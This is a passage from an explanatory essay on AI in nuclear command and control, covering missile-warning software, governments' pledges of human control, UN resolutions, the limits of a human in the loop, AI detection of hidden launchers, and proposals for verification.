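No state is known to let a language model decide on a nuclear launch, and several have promised to keep that decision with people. The simulations are therefore evidence about what could go wrong if a government gave a model that decision, or if leaders began to rely on a model's advice. They do not show that short warning times are pushing any government toward either.

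Language models may be more useful for studying strategy. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the British defence research institute RUSI, argues that nuclear theory depends on a handful of crises and a limited number of war games. Models can run many scenarios and expose the assumptions behind ideas such as deterrence during a war. RUSI insists that this does not justify letting them make nuclear decisions. If the same model plays both sides in a thousand simulated crises, the results also provide less evidence than they appear to, because the model may make the same mistake every time.

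## Present-day evidence: AI in nuclear command and promises of human control

Richard Correll, the commander of American nuclear forces, told Congress in March 2026 that artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning were "now integral" to his command's mission because they help it interpret huge streams of data. His predecessor had said in October 2024 that AI would provide "decision advantage" and could help combine conventional and nuclear forces. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) quotes both men as evidence that the major nuclear powers are moving quickly to put AI into nuclear operations. But in the quoted passages, neither man names a system or says whether AI's output reaches the officers who assess a missile warning. Correll also tied his remark to a Pentagon drive for an "AI-first" workforce, which gave him a reason to play up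 whatever AI his staff were using.

Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who had written about AI and nuclear stability in 2024, gave a more restrained account to War on the Rocks (2026). They said nuclear operations were "clearly taking a back seat" while the Pentagon adopted AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. They mentioned one exception, cybersecurity for nuclear communications. Both accounts could be right, because a headquarters can use AI daily for routine analysis while leaving its warning and launch systems largely unchanged.

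More is publicly known about missile warning. American early-warning radars already use semi-automated technology to detect and track launches, and people interpret the results, according to *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026). In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software to help the Space Force remove false missile tracks. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is likely to be a missile. In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the Pentagon, announced plans for a tool that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections that analysts might miss.

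Agahi also describes two uses that researchers have proposed. Software could compare the heat of a suspected launch with records of earlier ones, or look for unusual patterns in sensor data that point to a fault.

Past false alarms suggest what such tools could catch. A program that checks speed and altitude might have rejected the moon as a missile in 1960. It would probably have confirmed the Norwegian rocket of 1995 as a missile, because the rocket flew like one. It might not have helped in June 1980, when the error arose after the data had left the sensors.

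The remaining uses are less directly connected to a launch. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), in the Texas National Security Review, describes opportunities for AI in planning and in predictive maintenance, which uses data to estimate when a part will fail. An error in maintenance software could leave a missile out of service, but it would not produce a false warning of attack.

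| Task in the United States | Status in the public record | What the machine does |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting and tracking missiles by radar | In use | Processes data |
| Analysing data at Strategic Command | In use, but details not public | Processes data, perhaps also assesses it |
| Protecting nuclear communications from hackers | Work under way | Supports the system |
| Removing false missile tracks | In development in 2024 | Processes data |
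| Combining satellite, radar and intelligence data | Planned in September 2026 | Assesses a threat |
| Maintenance and planning | Proposed by analysts | Supports the system, or recommends |
| Suggesting a nuclear response during an attack | Proposed by some advocates, according to Kimball | Recommends |

Nothing in the table lets a machine launch a weapon. But the newer projects move from processing data towards assessing it, the step that worried Gromyko in 1969. Chris McGuire, who worked on the question at the White House in 2021, told ChinaTalk that it would be "profoundly wrong" to keep AI out of the whole nuclear command system, because AI will greatly improve early warning. He did want to keep it out of the decision to use the weapons.

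### Russia and China

Far less is public about Russia and China. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reports that Lora Saalman, of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), wrote in February 2026 that both the United States and China showed signs of integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and nuclear-related systems. The Irregular Warfare Center cites a SIPRI analysis from the same month on Chinese work to use AI in managing warships. That is evidence of military AI in general but reveals little about how China would handle a missile warning. In September 2026 China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that AI had moved from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one, but his example was the American and Israeli use of AI in the war with Iran.

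The evidence on Russia consists of Perimeter's old design, a retired general's remark that the system has been improved, and official assurances. None of this shows whether Russian engineers have added modern AI. There is more evidence on the United States because American commanders testify to Congress and companies advertise their contracts. A ranking of the three countries by their known use of AI would therefore mostly reflect how open they are.

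### What governments have promised

In 2021 a national commission on AI led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, recommended restricting AI in decisions to use nuclear weapons. That summer McGuire suggested that the United States rule out AI in these decisions, and Pentagon officials thought the idea odd. He said a sentence on it went into the 2022 review of nuclear policy almost because the officials had bigger things to worry about. The sentence appears in a paragraph about unintended escalation. Several governments have since made similar statements, and Kimball collects most of them.

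| Who and when | Main wording | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2022 policy review | A "human in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing" the President's decisions | National policy, which a President can change |
| United States, Britain and France, 2022 working paper | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" | Joint statement of policy |
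| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Matching accounts of a meeting |
| US Congress, 2024 | AI must not weaken the rule that carrying out the President's decisions takes "positive human actions" | Statement of policy in a statute |
| Russia, May 2026 | "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" | National report to a treaty conference |
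| United States, 2026 | A human in the loop "for informing and executing the President's decisions" | National report to the same conference |
| India, October 2026 | "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans" | Statement at the United Nations |

These promises cover different steps. The British and French wording includes the actions that inform a decision, so a person has to take part in the critical steps before the order and in the order itself. Biden and Xi mentioned only the decision. The act of Congress covers the steps after the decision, when crews carry out the President's order. The American report of 2026 keeps the word "informing" but leaves out "all actions critical to", so a government could now argue that one person somewhere in the chain is enough.

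Russia's sentence is the loosest, since people can play a "decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" even if a command rocket launches silo missiles without their crews, as Perimeter was designed to do. In the speech reported in News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026), India stated a principle but did not describe how its own command system applies it.

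The United States took a couple of years to obtain the Biden-Xi statement. Pranay Vaddi, who handled arms control at the White House, considered it a win to get the same sentence into both governments' accounts of a meeting, but told ChinaTalk, "I wouldn't call it an agreement." The statement has no definitions and no procedure for complaints. The first draft of a 2023 American declaration on the responsible military use of AI repeated the promise of human control over nuclear weapons, but the promise was missing from the published version.

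#### The votes at the United Nations

On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). The Assembly demanded "human control and oversight" over nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. It also urged nuclear powers to publish doctrines stating that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons", and to share information voluntarily about how they carry this out. Although the resolution uses the word "demands", General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not legally binding.

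The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists the opponents as the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. Mennesson and Harjani (2026) point out in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* that all the nuclear weapon states opposed the resolution or abstained.

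Voting against the resolution did not mean supporting automatic launch. Britain and France both voted no, although the text takes note of their commitment to human control without criticising it. A government that accepts human control could still object to the resolution's claim that nuclear disarmament is the only absolute guarantee against nuclear use. It could also object to the resolution's scope, which covers the whole command system and not just the decision to use nuclear weapons, as the Biden-Xi statement does. Mennesson and Harjani think the resolution has at least created a place to discuss the subject. ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from an Indian research group, is less hopeful because of rivalry among the nuclear powers and the gap between them and other states.

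The resolution put the subject on the Assembly's agenda for 2026. On 4 December that year, at a UN conference, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed countries to keep those weapons under human control. All nine nuclear-armed countries had boycotted the conference, according to The Straits Times' *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*.

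### What a human in the loop leaves open

Most people who hear about AI and nuclear weapons worry first that leaders will hand their judgement to a machine. Ford (2026) notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* that Biden and Xi addressed this worry. AI Frontiers argues that no government is likely to delegate a launch decision anyway. If so, their promise of human control forbids something that was already unlikely. An article in War on the Rocks warns that keeping AI from taking control of the weapons does little to reduce the real risks of an unintended launch.

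Suppose satellites detect a launch during a conventional war. One program combines the sensor data into a single assessment, "attack, 94% confidence". A second proposes and ranks three responses. A general reads both outputs to the President, who has three minutes to decide and takes the first option. People have informed the decision, made it and carried it out, so the government has kept every promise in the table. But software determined which facts the President heard and how certain they sounded, and he never learned which alternatives it had left out.

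Kimball expects something like this, with algorithms devising a menu of "adaptive targeting" moves for leaders who have little time. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024) had already made a related criticism, arguing that existing initiatives do not adequately address systems that advise commanders. York's "pre-programmed President" followed a plan that analysts had written years before, whereas Kimball's would follow one that a program had just written and that nobody had had time to criticise.

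A human in the loop needs time and independent evidence to do any good, and the promises include neither. For example, the false report on the Chinese ship had a human in the loop, the analyst who used a chatbot to write it.

Retired Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, thinks the greatest risks may lie outside nuclear command. In *Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Operations*, Shanahan (2026) argues that AI could change what commanders believe and speed up their decisions without having authority over a weapon. He distinguishes command and control, the authority to direct nuclear forces, from the hardware and software that make it possible. The surrounding conventional systems also matter because they shape the information a nuclear decision starts from, and the pledges of human control hardly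 cover them.

The Pentagon plans to connect conventional and nuclear command systems more closely. Kimball fears that an enemy's cyberattack on a conventional network could then look like an attack on the nuclear one. In the war with Iran, American forces used AI to help identify targets much faster. On 28 February 2026 a strike hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Agahi cites the strike as a warning against relying on AI assessments without properly checking the intelligence behind them. Showing that AI caused the deaths would require evidence about who chose the target and what they checked.

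### More time or less

The most attractive argument for AI in warning systems is that it would give leaders longer to think. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* accepts that software able to process large volumes of satellite and radar data could do this. Under launch on warning, duty officers need three minutes to assess an attack, which leaves a President one minute to decide if the missile comes from a nearby submarine, or 19 minutes if it comes from land. If software cut the assessment to one minute, the President would have three minutes or 21 minutes.

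Two extra minutes would matter a great deal in the submarine case. But the officers who dismissed the American false alarms used their time to check the warnings against other sources, not to do arithmetic. AI would help if it saved time by organising the data for those checks, but if it saved time by making them seem unnecessary, the President would have a worse assessment to consider, even with the two extra minutes.

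The opposite fear is that both sides will speed up together. In the 2025 resolution, member states worried about "shortened action and response windows", and AI Frontiers lists machine speed, arms racing and miscalculation as ways AI makes war more likely. The argument needs care, because a warhead that takes 30 minutes to arrive will still take 30 minutes, however quickly either side analyses the attack.

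AI can, however, shorten the conventional war that comes before a nuclear decision. Faster targeting might destroy radars, communication centres and mobile launchers in hours rather than days. The government under attack would have less time to negotiate, and its ability to retaliate would shrink while it waited. A cyberattack could create a similar problem. In the Straits Times article, American and Chinese experts warn that an AI system interfering with a nuclear command network could leave a government minutes to decide whether its rival had attacked.

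#### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

AI could also push leaders to decide faster by making it dangerous to wait. A country can survive an attack and still retaliate if its weapons are hard to find. Kimball and Shanahan fear that AI that monitors other states' nuclear forces will weaken those states' confidence that they can retaliate. Their leaders might then build more weapons, or fire the ones they have before losing them.

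Continuous monitoring matters because the area in which a mobile launcher could be grows with the time since it was last seen. An hour after a satellite sees it, a launcher on a truck that drives at 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere in a circle of about 5,000 square kilometres. If satellites pass every ten minutes, the circle shrinks to about 140 square kilometres. Roads and terrain narrow the search further. More satellites provide more images than analysts can examine in time, and software that recognises a launcher in each new image removes that limit.

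Submarines are harder to find because satellites cannot directly see a vessel deep in the ocean, so most detection depends on sound. After a day, a submarine moving quietly at 10 kilometres an hour could be anywhere in about 180,000 square kilometres. AI might help distinguish its faint noise from that of waves, whales and merchant ships. The former officials who spoke to ChinaTalk treated transparent oceans, in which submarines could no longer hide, as a future possibility, and nobody has shown publicly that AI can track a fleet of missile submarines.

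An attacker would also have to find nearly all of a country's submarines at once. If it had a 90% chance of locating each one at any moment, and each search were independent, it would find all of a group of ten only 35% of the time, and a single survivor could still devastate the attacker's cities. At the same odds, a country with one submarine on patrol, like Britain or France, would have only a 10% chance of keeping it hidden, so better detection threatens small forces first. The searches might not be independent, though, because a method that exposed one submarine could expose others of the same design.

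The owners would respond by using decoys, moving when satellites were out of view, or feeding false data to the enemy's software. But a government can start to worry without proof that an enemy can find its launchers. In Ellsberg's terms, a force that looked well hidden would begin to look like missiles in silos again, and the threshold for striking first would fall. The incentive to launch on warning that York described would return, even for weapons built to remove it.

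#### Predicting a launch

Some American planning aims to stop missiles before they take off. The Pentagon calls this "left of launch", after the left-hand side of a timeline. Army and Navy chiefs used the phrase in a 2014 memo on missile defence, according to The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*. The methods include cyberattacks, sabotage and strikes on launchers. AI could help predict when an enemy is about to fire and find the equipment to disable.

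The article focuses on Rhombus, an American company that won a $200 million Air Force contract for an AI platform to support strategic decisions. Rhombus also reportedly tracks North Korean missile launches for a government client. One of its products made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000 (78%) were accurate. The New Republic infers that the same technology could guide attacks on nuclear forces. The contract and the launch tracking make that plausible, but neither shows that any commander would strike because the software predicted a launch.

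The 78% figure is also weak evidence of how well the software would predict a nuclear attack, because it covers many kinds of predictions. Suppose the software were right 78% of the time, both when an attack was coming and when none was, and the chance of an attack during a crisis month was 1%. In 10,000 such months it would correctly predict 78 attacks and wrongly predict 2,178. Only about 3.5% of its warnings would be true. Even at 99% accuracy, half of its warnings would be false.

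Such a warning might justify a telephone call to the other government or an order to disperse bombers. It could also calm a crisis. Rhombus officials say their system identified activity at Pakistani bases that observers could have mistaken for preparations for nuclear escalation. Bombing a launcher on the same evidence would be a first strike, whereas a country using launch on warning at least waits until sensors report a missile in flight.

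### The end of New START

New START, the last treaty that capped the US and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026. The 2010 treaty limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. It was already providing little information before it expired, because on-site inspections had ended in 2020 and Russia had suspended its participation in 2023.

Kimball warns that both countries could now enlarge their arsenals for the first time in decades. They could do so fairly quickly by adding warheads to their existing missiles. If they added them to missiles in silos, one attacking warhead could again destroy several warheads, as in York's day. Without inspectors, each side also has to rely more on its own satellites and on the software that interprets their data.

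Kimball proposes that the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty freeze their strategic launchers at current numbers. Russia and the United States each have fewer than 800, China has about 550 including unfilled silos, and Britain and France have about 96 between them. Satellites could check most of this. Like the 1972 freeze, however, it would limit launchers but leave each side free to add warheads. China would also have to accept a lower number than its two main rivals while it is still building.

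### Making human control something others can check

Arms Control Today, the Arms Control Association's magazine, published two articles in November 2026 on how to limit these risks. One, *AI and Nuclear Command*, argues that humans will keep meaningful launch authority only if security agreements turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards. Kimball, who directs the association, had suggested in July that warning software stay physically disconnected from launch authority, that planners not use AI to select nuclear targets, either in advance or during a war, and that nuclear-armed states report regularly to a standing group of government experts. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* also suggests independent audits.

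Physical disconnection is the clearest of these rules, since an inspector could in principle look for a connection. It would change little in the United States, where a President already has to give an order between the warning and the launch. It also cannot prevent the problem described above, because an assessment can mislead the President as badly by telephone as by cable. A ban on AI in target selection goes further, but planners have used computers for decades, and someone would have to decide which programs count as AI. Outsiders could not tell from the finished plan which programs the planners had used.

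Checking software is much harder than counting missiles, because a program, unlike a silo, can change overnight. The Federation of American Scientists warns that countries may have no way to verify that others keep their weapons under human control, and Vaddi called each military's integration of AI a well-kept secret. A government that let a rival inspect its command system would also reveal where to attack it.

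National auditors with security clearances could avoid that problem. They might plant false assessments in exercises and count how many officers reject them. Both the auditors and other governments would still have to trust the results. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, a 2025 Arms Control Association article, Shanahan warned that no current simulation can capture the whole command system in a real crisis. He called exercises crucial but insufficient, and argued for precaution.

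Before a summit in September 2026, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution proposed that the United States and China let only people start AI-enabled cyberattacks on each other's nuclear command systems. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wanted a military hotline for AI incidents and a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two governments could not use the term for different degrees of automation. Neither government endorsed the proposals, and The Straits Times reported that Washington feared restraints would slow its technology.

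At the summit, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue on superintelligence, with the next exchange due by November. The Chinese account added that AI "must be kept under human control", a general statement that did not mention nuclear weapons. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out that these measures have no enforcement or verification and should not count as arms control. They are closer to the voluntary confidence-building measures of the Cold War, which were meant to make accidents easier to explain. A hotline can help explain an accident only if someone answers within minutes and the other side believes the explanation.

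Kimball's most far-reaching proposal, which has little to do with AI, is that nuclear-armed states abandon postures that call for prompt retaliation. An officer or President misled by a program would then have hours to discover the mistake, whatever software had caused it. But a government can risk waiting only if it believes its weapons and commanders would survive an attack, and AI that finds hidden launchers would weaken that belief.
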